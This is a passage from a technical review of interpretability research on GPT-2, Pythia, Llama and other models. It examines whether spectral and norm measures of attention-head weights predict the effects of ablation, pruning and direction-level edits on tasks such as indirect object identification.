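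The same signature, a connection between a previous-token head and a later head's keys, can fail to identify induction heads in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The later head shifts this position forward by one and attends there. It still performs induction, but it gets the information through its queries instead of its keys.

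This second mechanism relies on position information in the residual stream, which Pythia models do not add. Their induction heads should therefore depend on previous-token heads. Consistent with this, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that heads with the induction pattern composed more strongly with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (all p at most 0.0083). Comparing heads within the same layers is a stricter test than comparing them with the average head, as Wang and colleagues did for name movers. The p-values show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how much of the heads' effect depends on the connection.

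Ablation gives some support for the connection. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, while ablating matched random heads raised it to 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, ablating nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 1.00% to zero, while ablating matched random heads raised it to 2.20%. These results are only modest evidence because both models did so poorly on the task before ablation.

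A head can also have the weights of an induction head but matter to a task for another reason. The IOI circuit contains induction heads that attend from the second mention of the repeated name to the token after its first mention. Wang and colleagues found that these heads and the duplicate token heads pass later heads the position of the repeated name's first mention, whereas copying would pass on the token they attend to. Patching in outputs from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop seen when they patched the later heads directly, while outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8%. The copying part of the induction heads' OV matrices therefore explains their behaviour on repeated text but not their importance on the IOI task.

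Even on copying tasks, a clear induction pattern does not guarantee that ablating a head will have a large effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that ablating the top induction head in the GPT-2 family had a weak or non-significant effect.

### Successor heads

When a successor head attends to an item in a sequence, such as a day, number or month, it raises the logit of the next item. For example, attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied these heads using the same kind of expanded OV matrix as McDougall and colleagues, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the "effective OV circuit". The label "successor head" describes what the head outputs, so it can apply to a head even if no one has measured the effect of ablating it.

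General spectral measures would not detect a successor head. Suppose an OV matrix maps each of ten tokens to the next with strength 1, and the last back to the first. Its singular values are all 1, so its effective rank is 10, the same as for a matrix that copies all ten tokens. Its eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle, so their real parts add up to zero and its copying score is 0, as expected for a random matrix. We can see the structure only if we label the rows and columns with tokens and notice that the large entries are one step away from the diagonal.

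Gould and colleagues examined such a table for the words "first" to "tenth". The head promoted the next word and showed a clear bias against earlier ones. They also found features in the head's input that represent numbers by their last digit, so the same feature can serve several number sequences. But the bias against earlier words did not appear when they passed these features through the OV matrix, so the features explain only part of what the matrix does with numbers.

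The table also covers only part of what the head does on natural text. Gould and colleagues searched 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, for places where the successor head in Pythia-1.4B was important for predicting the next token. They found four distinct kinds of behaviour, and only one was producing the next item in a sequence. An ablation on ordinary text would combine the effects of all four, so the successor pattern could explain at most some of the damage. It should predict the damage much better on prompts that list days or numbers.

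### A model with two heads

L10H7's weights alone leave much of its attention unexplained, because the head depends on what dozens of earlier components write. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model with only one layer, which has two heads and no MLP or layer normalisation. The model's vocabulary has six names and two marker tokens, and its residual stream has eight dimensions. It receives sequences such as "John Mary Mary" between the markers, instead of sentences, and has to answer "John". Only 60 sequences are possible, and Adhikari trained the model on all of them.

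A version of the model with one head could not solve the task. It divided its attention almost evenly and copied both names, so each had a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model was always right. The first head raises the logits of both names, and the second raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. If each contribution has size 1, the right name gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the wrong one gets 1 − 1 = 0. Adhikari notes that the second head's output also contains some of what the first one contributes, so their roles are not completely separate.

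The two heads make up the whole attention layer, so no selection was needed, and each head can be compared only with the other. Each head has an inner size of four, so every expanded matrix has at most four non-zero eigenvalues, few enough to inspect them all. The eigenvalues of the first head's OV matrix indicate plain copying, as its role requires. Half of those of the second head's OV matrix are positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as copying in some directions and reversal in others.

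The first head's QK matrix has one eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a complex pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i. Applying the formula for the copying score gives

(−5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3) / (5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8) ≈ −0.06.

The score is therefore close to neutral. The second head has a dominant eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65, which indicates that its weights strongly suppress matches between a token and itself.

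Even here, the spectra do not explain everything. As with the name movers, the choice of name depends on attention, not on the OV matrix. The QK spectra describe only how tokens match each other, but attention in this model also depends on position. When Adhikari gave all six names the same embedding, the first head's attention pattern hardly changed, so it finds the names by their positions. Its nearly neutral QK score is consistent with this but is not enough to show it.

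The roles also depend on how the model was trained. A model retrained without position information reached an accuracy of about 70%, and both of its heads attended mainly to the right name. Adhikari does not report the effect of ablating one head in the original model. The logit contributions suggest that the model would be unable to choose between the names without the second head, but the spectra have not been compared with an ablation effect.

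### What the signatures have in common

In each case, the useful property relates particular inputs to particular outputs. A name raises its own logit, a predicted word lowers its own logit, or "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday". Researchers can derive such a property from the head's proposed role. None of these roles implies a low effective rank, and L10H7 could not suppress most of the vocabulary with only one or two directions.

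The OV matrix has also been easier to interpret than the QK matrix. Name movers and L10H7 are in late layers and mostly affect the logits directly, so researchers can translate their outputs into tokens. Their QK matrices are harder to interpret because their attention depends on what earlier heads and MLPs have written to the residual stream, and much of that does not correspond to any token.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) proposes a more general measure, ρ, which is low when a head's attention depends little on rotary position encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ tended to have higher induction scores, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were always within the lowest 7–30% of ρ values. In a model with 1,000 heads, the lowest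 30% would be 300 heads, so low ρ alone would not identify the ten strongest. The paper's explanation is that induction matches content regardless of position, which makes low ρ necessary but not sufficient. The copying and matching tests are more informative because they check what the head matches and what it writes.

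## Do weight measures predict importance across all heads?

Name movers, L10H7 and successor heads have weights that match their roles, but these examples don't show how common such matches are, because researchers mostly inspected heads they already had a reason to study. A fairer test is to compute a weight measure for every head in a model, pick heads by that measure alone, and check whether ablating them does more damage than ablating other heads. Measures designed to detect one particular operation have done fairly well in such tests. There is much less evidence for measures of general strength, such as a matrix norm.

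### Searching every head for an operation

MAPS, a method that Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searches all of a model's heads for a chosen operation, such as turning a country into its capital. It works in four steps:

1. Write the operation as a list of token pairs, such as France and Paris, or Egypt and Cairo.
2. Expand the head's OV matrix with the embedding and unembedding, which gives a score for every combination of an attended token and an output token. (In most models, MAPS first passes the embeddings through the first MLP, as in the copy score for name movers.)
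3. For each country, check whether its capital is among the k output tokens with the highest scores.
4. Calculate the percentage of pairs that pass.

For most operations, k is 10, except in Llama 3.1, where it is 25 because the vocabulary is larger. MAPS reverses the sign of the scores to find heads that suppress the capital instead of promoting it.

A head counts as performing the operation if at least 15% of the pairs pass. This threshold is low, since the list for the Pythia models has 32 countries and five correct capitals are enough. Random matrices still rarely reach it. Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same mean and spread as the OV matrices in each layer, and tested them on the full set of up to 20 operations. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any operation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

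Elhelo and Geva then checked whether the heads' weights predict their behaviour. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight score and this behaviour was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for giving the last letter of a word. For many operations, then, the OV matrix is a good predictor of what a head writes, but these correlations don't show whether the model depends on that output.

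### Does removing those heads damage the operation?

Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by their weight scores and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They also tested the model without the top-ranked heads on control tasks that require other operations. The table gives six of their results, chosen to include both failures and successes.

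| Model | Operation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
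| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| GPT-2 xl | Object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |

The result for capitals in Llama-3.1 8B is impressive. Elhelo and Geva found the 19 heads, less than 2% of the model's 1,024, without running the model. Removing them destroyed most of the model's ability to name capitals but left its performance on the control tasks intact.

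Most of the heads MAPS finds are in the middle and upper layers, but the random heads can come from any layer, so the comparison doesn't control for depth. The control tasks largely address this, because they test the model with the same heads removed. If the capital heads mattered only because of their depth, removing them should have harmed other tasks too. This argument fails for some operations. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads that turn an object into its category (such as "tiger" into "animal") damaged the control task almost as much as the category task.

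The method also predicts less in the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B. Accuracy fell by more than a third of its original value for only 2 of the 11 operations tested. Other heads or the MLPs may perform the same operations, or later layers may compensate.

Even the successful tests removed heads in groups, with up to 250 removed at a time. They show that the group includes heads the model needs, but not that a head with a score of 60% matters more than one with a score of 30%. The scores would have to order individual heads correctly to predict their ranking by ablation.

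### How many heads copy names?

The original study of the IOI circuit compared the name movers' copy scores only with the average head's, so it did not show how many other heads also copy names. MAPS classes 24 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as copying names, including all three name movers and six of the eight backup name movers. It also classes both negative name movers as suppressing names.

The other 15 heads that copy names are neither name movers nor backups. Their weight scores have a correlation of 0.94 with their outputs on text, so they are not obvious misclassifications. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may be active on tasks that nobody has studied.

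Of the 24 heads that copy names, 9 (about 38%) are name movers or backups, compared with 11 of all 144 heads (about 8%). The weights are therefore informative, but most of the heads that copy names have no known part in moving names on this task.

These counts give a Jaccard index of 0.35 between the 24 heads that copy names and the 11 name movers and backups. This index covers only one role in the circuit. Mechanistic Validity's site estimates the more general overlap between weight analysis and patching at 0.61 in one place and close to 0 in another. Both of the site's figures are unverified.

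MAPS can also describe a head without being given an operation to look for. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most, lists the five outputs the head promotes most for each, and uses GPT-4o to look for a pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Its judgements about whether a pattern was present matched those of human judges in 80% of the cases they checked. If more than half of all heads have a recognisable operation, having one can't be what makes a head important.

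### Finding heads by their connections

A head's role also depends on which other heads it reads from and writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether the projection kernel and the composition score can pick out heads with known roles. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using the IOI circuit and adding heads that scored high for previous-token attention or induction. They then ranked all pairs of an earlier and a later head by connection strength and measured how concentrated the labelled heads were near the top.

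The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of the heads would score 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Connection to the later head's | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The projection kernel does clearly better than the composition score, which is barely above chance on average. The projection kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). For value connections in GPT-2 small, however, two standard measures of similarity between matrices did better, scoring above 0.4.

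The projection kernel also misses some known connections. In the IOI circuit, duplicate token heads and induction heads pass information to the heads that steer the name movers' attention, but their projection kernels with those heads' key weights are small.

More importantly, this tests against labels, not ablation effects, and some of the labels come from attention patterns alone. A head can also have strong connections without being important. For instance, L4H7 writes to directions that many later heads read, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position, so it may relay information that the residual stream would carry forward anyway. They leave open how much L4H7 adds.

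### Pruning heads by their norms

Researchers often make a model smaller by pruning it, which means permanently removing some of its parts, so they have a practical reason to predict which heads matter. Choosing parts by the norm of a weight matrix takes little compute. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads of GPT-2 small by the Frobenius norm of W_O and compared these scores with Taylor importance, which multiplies each number in a head's output by the gradient of the loss, takes absolute values and adds them up. Taylor importance is close to the first-order formula for ablation, except that positive and negative effects cannot cancel.

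The measure of damage was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the ten heads with the smallest norms raised the perplexity of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text from 34.86 to 37.14. Removing the three heads with the lowest Taylor importance instead raised it to 35.20. This is weak evidence of which score is better, because the norm test removed more than three times as many heads. Neither test included a comparison with removing random heads, so the result doesn't show that the norm beats chance.

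The numbers of heads differ because the study derives them from the scores. It keeps

N_eff = (Σ s_h)² / Σ s_h²

heads, where s_h is the score of head h. This is the same kind of count as the participation ratio, applied to heads instead of singular values. It came to 134.0 for the norms and 141.4 for Taylor importance. From these counts we can work out that the norms had a standard deviation of about 27% of their mean, and the Taylor scores only about 14%.

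By the Taylor measure, the heads of GPT-2 small are almost equally important on ordinary text, which leaves little variation for any weight property to predict. Taking absolute values probably contributes to this evenness, since a head with thousands of small effects that cancel out would still score high.

The norm of W_O has a more basic problem, because rescaling W_O and W_V can change the norm without changing what the head computes. The same objection applies to the norm of the query weights, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. Their study does include random pruning. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the heads in GPT-2 small, then measured perplexity on simple stories and accuracy on the IOI and greater-than tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from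 the year 1732 to the year 17" and must give a later year.

| Heads removed | Chosen by | Perplexity | IOI accuracy | Greater-than accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.5 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| 30% | Low query norm | 23.4 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 30% | Random | 140.1 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 50% | Low query norm | 41.2 | 45.7% | 53.5% |
| 50% | Random | 140.7 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| 70% | Low query norm | 83.8 | 47.9% | 17.7% |
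| 70% | Random | 538.4 | 41.6% | 8.2% |

The query norm may predict general importance less well than it appears to in pruning experiments. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that removing heads with low norms raised perplexity far less than removing random ones, but they chose the low-norm heads from the whole model and the random heads in equal proportions from every layer. QK norms in GPT-2 small fall with depth, so the low-norm heads probably came mostly from later layers. Random pruning always removed some heads from layer 0, where Huang found three of the five most important heads for copying.

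The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of depth. It also relies on a single random draw at each pruning level. Perplexity under random pruning hardly changed between 30% and 50%, which suggests that a few particular heads caused most of the damage.

### Low-norm heads in the IOI circuit

The same experiment shows how badly a norm can predict importance for a specific task. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the half of the heads with the lowest query norms, they removed all 13 name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers. A random half of the model's 144 heads would include all 13 less than once in 10,000 draws. In this model, the heads that write the answer on the IOI task therefore have low query norms, although the pruning rule assumes that heads with low norms matter least.

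Depth is again the likely reason, because all 13 heads are in the last three layers. The association is weak for the circuit as a whole. Removing 30% of the model's heads by norm removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads, while chance would remove about 8.

The same pruning hurt performance on the greater-than task much less. With half of the heads removed, IOI accuracy was no better than guessing between the two names, while greater-than accuracy was still 53.5%. The removed heads included L10H7 and L11H10, which also belong to the greater-than circuit, but that task relies mostly on MLPs. The norm gives each head a single score, so it can't reflect differences in a head's importance between behaviours.

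### Symmetry and rank in activations

Two further studies found links between structure and importance, but the structure was in what the heads computed on text, not in their weights.

Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, averaged each head's attention pattern over a few texts and tested whether it depended only on the distance between positions. A head that always attends to the previous token has such a pattern. The test shifts all positions by the same amount, either before or after applying the pattern, and measures how much the two results differ. The score is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ as much as they would for a random matrix. In GPT-2 small, 7 of the 144 heads scored below 0.5, which Thornton calls positional, and 124 scored above 0.9.

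Thornton then zero-ablated each head and measured the rise in perplexity. The rank correlation between the symmetry score and this rise was moderate, at −0.402, so heads with more positional patterns tended to be more important. Orthogonal rankings would have a correlation near zero, yet Thornton calls the two rankings orthogonal in the abstract because their top-20 lists share no heads.

The two results are compatible if the lists contain the 20 most positional heads and the 20 least important ones. Thornton's introduction supports this reading, because it contrasts the heads chosen for replacement with those chosen for deletion. In that case the empty overlap is simply what a negative correlation would lead us to expect. It is also weak evidence, since two unrelated lists of 20 would have no head in common about 4% of the time. (Thornton puts the overlap expected by chance at 20.8%. That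 is correct for lists of 30 heads, but for lists of 20 it is 13.9%.)

Symmetry itself probably does not make a head important. The positional heads in GPT-2 small are all in the first five layers, and Thornton does not compare heads within a layer. Positional heads also had almost the same average importance as the heads scoring above 0.9.

A different experiment in the study is more informative about the QK matrix. Thornton replaced the attention of the six most positional heads, including L4H7, with fixed patterns that ignore the content of the text, and perplexity rose by only 0.3%. This suggests that what these heads contribute on ordinary text hardly depends on their QK matrices matching one token with another. The evaluation used only six texts, so it could have missed rarer uses of matching.

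The other study, *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026), concerns linear attention, in which each head compresses the text so far into a fixed-size matrix called its state. It found that heads with low-rank states were indispensable, while those with high-rank states were largely redundant. This doesn't establish that important heads have a few dominant directions in their weights, because a state depends on the input text. A head with a high-rank OV matrix could still have a low-rank state if it stores only a few kinds of information.

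### Heads whose weights and importance disagree

Suitable weights don't always make a head important. A search of OV matrices alone, such as MAPS, would have picked out the head in the Nietzsche model that could complete brackets but couldn't find the right bracket to complete.

To make one pruned version of GPT-2 small, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the lowest norms and left every attention head intact. The name movers' direct contribution to the IOI logit difference dropped from 3.58 to −1.10, and the model's accuracy fell to 17.7%, far worse than guessing. L9H6 put 0.65 of its attention on the wrong name and 0.05 on the right one. The name movers apparently still copied whatever name they attended to, but their damaged inputs made them attend to the wrong one.

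The name movers' weights hadn't changed, so every weight measure would give them the same score before and after pruning, but their effect on the task changed sign. Pruning on this scale is an extreme change to a head's inputs, and a normal change of prompt would rarely alter them as much. Still, the case shows that even when a head's weights match its role very closely, they don't determine the size or direction of its effect.

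The induction score, a measure based on attention, has a similar weakness. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads with high induction scores, leaving out those that also scored high for carrying information about the task as a whole. This harmed the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples little more than ablating random heads did. The excluded heads mattered much more. A head may therefore perform induction well on repeated text but contribute little to a task that seems to call for it.

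### Adding the head's actual inputs

These failures suggest combining the OV matrix with what the head attends to and receives on the task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does this with a method called LOCOS, which is meant to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant sentence share no words. For example, the answer to a question about Paris might be "Yuki" because one sentence connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" could help by writing "Yuki", even though it doesn't copy the words it attends to.

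For each position j in the text, LOCOS calculates how much the head adds to the logit of the correct answer y:

φ_j = A_tj u_yᵀ W_OV x_j,

where t is the position at which the model gives the answer, and u_y is the unembedding vector of y. This is the first-order formula with the gradient replaced by a fixed direction, so it includes only the head's direct effect on the answer. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The subtraction removes heads that would promote the answer wherever they looked.

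Gema and colleagues tested the scores in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo families. They ablated a head by replacing its query with its average query, so that its attention no longer responded to the question. They then measured how closely the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced this overlap from 0.401 to zero, though the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts that weren't in the text. Ablating heads chosen by an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, reduced the overlap to 0.292. Ablating random heads made little difference.

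To see how much of this success came from the OV matrix, Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with attention alone. Ablating the heads chosen by LOCOS did more damage in three models and about the same damage in two others. Attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating its top 20 heads reduced the measure to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Overall, including the OV matrix made the method more reliable across models.

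LOCOS's success is partly built into its method, because it selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, and disabling them should lower that logit. To address this objection, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which did no damage. They describe these as heads that promote the answer from other parts of the text. But a head can also get a negative score by attending to the relevant sentence and lowering the answer's logit, much as L10H7 lowers the logits of names. Removing such a head should do no harm, so the control is less decisive than they suggest.

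Results on other tasks are better evidence, because those tasks weren't used to choose the heads. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the same 50 heads reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.55 to 0.08. The advantage over older methods was less consistent. Across six models and two such benchmarks, ablating the heads selected by LOCOS did the most damage in 6 of the 12 combinations.

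LOCOS is also much better at finding an important group of heads than at ranking the heads within it. Gema and colleagues compared the ten heads that scored highest on LOCOS with the ten that had the largest effects in activation patching. The lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though even that is more than chance would produce in models with hundreds of heads. One likely reason for the small overlap is that LOCOS measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer, while patching also detects heads that affect the answer by changing what later heads do.

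## Does changing the weight structure change the head's effect?

Researchers can test which part of a head's weights matters by changing part of the QK or OV matrix and leaving the rest of the head intact. Most such experiments use GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already assigned roles to many heads.

### Removing one direction at a time

For an OV matrix, the experiment has four steps:

1. Decompose the matrix into its singular directions, W_OV = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.
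2. Set one singular value to zero, or set all but a few to zero.
3. Split the edited matrix back into W_O and W_V, so that the model can run. Any split with the right product will do.
4. Measure the damage on the task, and compare it with the damage from ablating the whole head and from removing other directions of equal strength.

To first order, removing direction k lowers the metric by that direction's term in the formula for the ablation effect, and the terms add up to the effect of ablating the whole head. Some terms can be negative, so removing one direction can lower the metric more than ablating the whole head. For example, if three directions contribute 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, ablating the whole head lowers the metric by 1.0, but removing only the first direction lowers it by 1.2.

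Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for the head's effect, and keeping only that direction tests whether it is sufficient. Directions, like heads, can be redundant, in which case the two tests can give different results.

The control directions must have singular values similar to the tested direction's, because removing a singular value of 10 will usually change the head's output more than removing a singular value of 1. Even then, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the task's inputs may have almost no component along a control direction. Removing that direction would barely change the output, and the tested direction would look special only because the inputs have a larger component along it. A stricter control would also match the size of the change in the head's output.

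Editing a QK matrix changes attention scores, but how a head divides its attention depends only on the differences between those scores. Suppose a head gives two names scores of 4 and 2, and so divides its attention between them 0.88 to 0.12. If one direction in the matrix adds 2 to the first score only, removing it makes the split even. If it adds 2 to both scores, removing it leaves the split unchanged.

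Testing whether a summary measure such as effective rank matters would need a different kind of edit. For example, a researcher could make all of a head's singular values equal while keeping its singular directions and Frobenius norm. None of the experiments below does this, so they provide evidence about particular directions but not about how the singular values are distributed.

### Channels between the IOI heads

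In the IOI circuit, four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) call them inhibition heads in *Talking Heads* and look in their weights for the signal they send to the name mover L9H9.

The ordinary composition score was little help. Pairs of heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 directions and scored each one separately. For a single direction the score reduces to

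‖W′u_k‖ / ‖W′‖,

because σ_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The score then measures how strongly the later head reads a direction, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes it.

One or two directions now stood out in each inhibition head. For instance, the third-strongest direction of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Two directions of L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, also stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads. But no direction stood out in the connection between L4H11, a previous-token head, and L5H5, an induction head, so not every known connection runs through one or two singular directions.

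To test these channels, Merullo and colleagues measured the inhibition score, which is how much more L9H9 attends to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. The score averages about 0.7 in the unedited model. Zeroing the single best-connected direction in one inhibition head generally lowered it by 7–14%, to roughly 0.60–0.65, though editing L7H3 had little effect. This loss is modest, but the other three inhibition heads were still intact.

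A second edit kept just one direction in each of the four heads. With the best-connected directions, the inhibition score was 0.3, a little under half of its normal value. With the control directions, which had the largest singular values, it was only 0.04. A researcher who looked only at the directions with the largest singular values would therefore have missed the channel. The rest of the effect is still unexplained, and it may depend on weaker directions or on several directions acting together.

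The connection scores alone would not have identified the inhibition heads. The direction most strongly connected to the name mover, L9H9, belongs to another head, L8H3, and removing that direction lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to attend to words that would be plausible continuations. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on "book", compared with about 5% when the verb doesn't suit the noun. Its weights do link it strongly to the name mover, but the model doesn't use that link for the IOI task.

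### What the inhibition signal contains

Merullo and colleagues next replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one output direction. For the second-strongest direction of L8H10, multiples of one sign made L9H9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it attend less to the second. Random heads and unrelated directions did not have the same effect. Because the replacement contained no information about the prompt, the direction must encode position rather than a particular name. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the circuit passes along the position of the repeated name.

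These replacements change activations instead of weights, so they are open to Makelov and colleagues' objection about dormant pathways. In response, Merullo and colleagues swapped only the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical IOI prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the logit difference, and the model gave the other prompt's answer 35% of the time. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% and produced the other answer 45.1% of the time. The directions read from the weights therefore had an effect fairly close to that of a direction chosen to maximise it. The weight edits are less open to the objection because they only weaken an existing signal.

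The channel also appears in Pythia-160M, where one inhibition head, L6H6, works mainly through a single direction. Merullo and colleagues took this direction from the fully trained model and added it to the same head's weights from earlier in training, which strengthened the inhibition. Subtracting it weakened the inhibition.

### Why the order of a list matters

GPT-2 small is bad at identifying which item is missing from a list. Merullo and colleagues gave it prompts that named several objects to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order, leaving the model to supply the missing one. Its accuracy fell as the list grew and depended heavily on where the missing object had first appeared. The model was biased towards the last item, whether or not it was correct.

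The inhibition heads are also active on this task, and attend to the objects that have already been repeated. Changing one direction could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object, but changing three together could move it to any object in a short list. Merullo and colleagues tried a grid of values for the three directions and recorded which object L9H9 attended to most. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

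This suggests that the errors occur because the model marks list positions in a small space, which becomes crowded. To test this, Merullo and colleagues set the three directions to values in the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three. On lists of eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four.

The improvement shows that the channel can control which object the model retrieves, but it is weaker evidence that crowding causes the errors. The intervention supplied the correct answer's position, and any effective way of doing so should have helped. The intervention also didn't edit the weights, although the paper's abstract mentions weight editing alongside the gain in accuracy.

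### Learned masks over every direction

The inhibition heads were known before anyone decomposed them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead let an optimiser choose among the singular directions of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They first added the bias terms to each matrix, so a head's value bias also counts. Each direction then gets a mask m_k between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

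KL divergence from the full model's predictions + λ Σ m_k.

The first term rewards the masked model for matching the original, and the second penalises every direction it keeps. In OV and MLP matrices, a masked direction takes the value it would have on a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version with a different answer. In QK matrices, the masked part is deleted instead, because a second set of attention scores would interfere with the first.

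The table shows the results on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked model makes the same top prediction as the full model.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
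| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

If the optimiser had spread the kept directions evenly on the IOI task, each QK matrix would have kept five or six of its 64 directions, few enough to make the whole head look like too coarse a unit. The pronoun result is the most convincing. On the greater-than task, an exact match of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning had minimal impact, but the task accepts many years as answers, so a changed prediction may still be correct.

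The masks were high in the name movers and other known IOI heads, and lower elsewhere. Within the QK matrix of L9H6, Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions with different functions. The strongest attends to the first token of any text, the 7th separates names from actions such as "went", and the 28th responds to names. Their masks were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the optimiser kept the weakest of the three most fully. Ablating L9H6 would remove all three functions together.

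It is less certain that these are three separate mechanisms, because many individual directions are poorly determined in most of GPT-2 small's QK matrices. Another choice of directions might divide the functions differently, and the masks can't correct for this because they only scale the directions the decomposition provides.

A learned mask also selects among directions. The heads alone have 18,576 masks (64 for each QK matrix and 65 for each OV matrix), all fitted on 1,000 IOI prompts. Held-out prompts can show whether the chosen directions work on new sentences, but not whether a different set would have worked equally well. Ahmad and colleagues report that their sets matched the model much better than random directions or the directions with the largest singular values. This rules out that any small set would do, but doesn't show that the full model relies on the learned set. They acknowledge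 that the masks don't establish each direction's causal role.

### A strong direction that the task does not use

The pronoun task gives a clear case where the largest singular value is a poor guide to causal importance. The strongest OV direction of L11H7 has a singular value of 22.07, and the tokens it promotes most include "herself" and "her". Based on the weights, one would expect this direction to help choose between "he" and "she", but its mask was close to zero.

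The reason is that the input activates this direction about equally on both kinds of prompt, by 0.755 on average when the answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she". With a singular value of 22.07, the direction's output therefore differs between them by only 22.07 × 0.019 ≈ 0.4. The strongest direction of L10H9 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation differs by 0.925, so its output differs by about 8.5.

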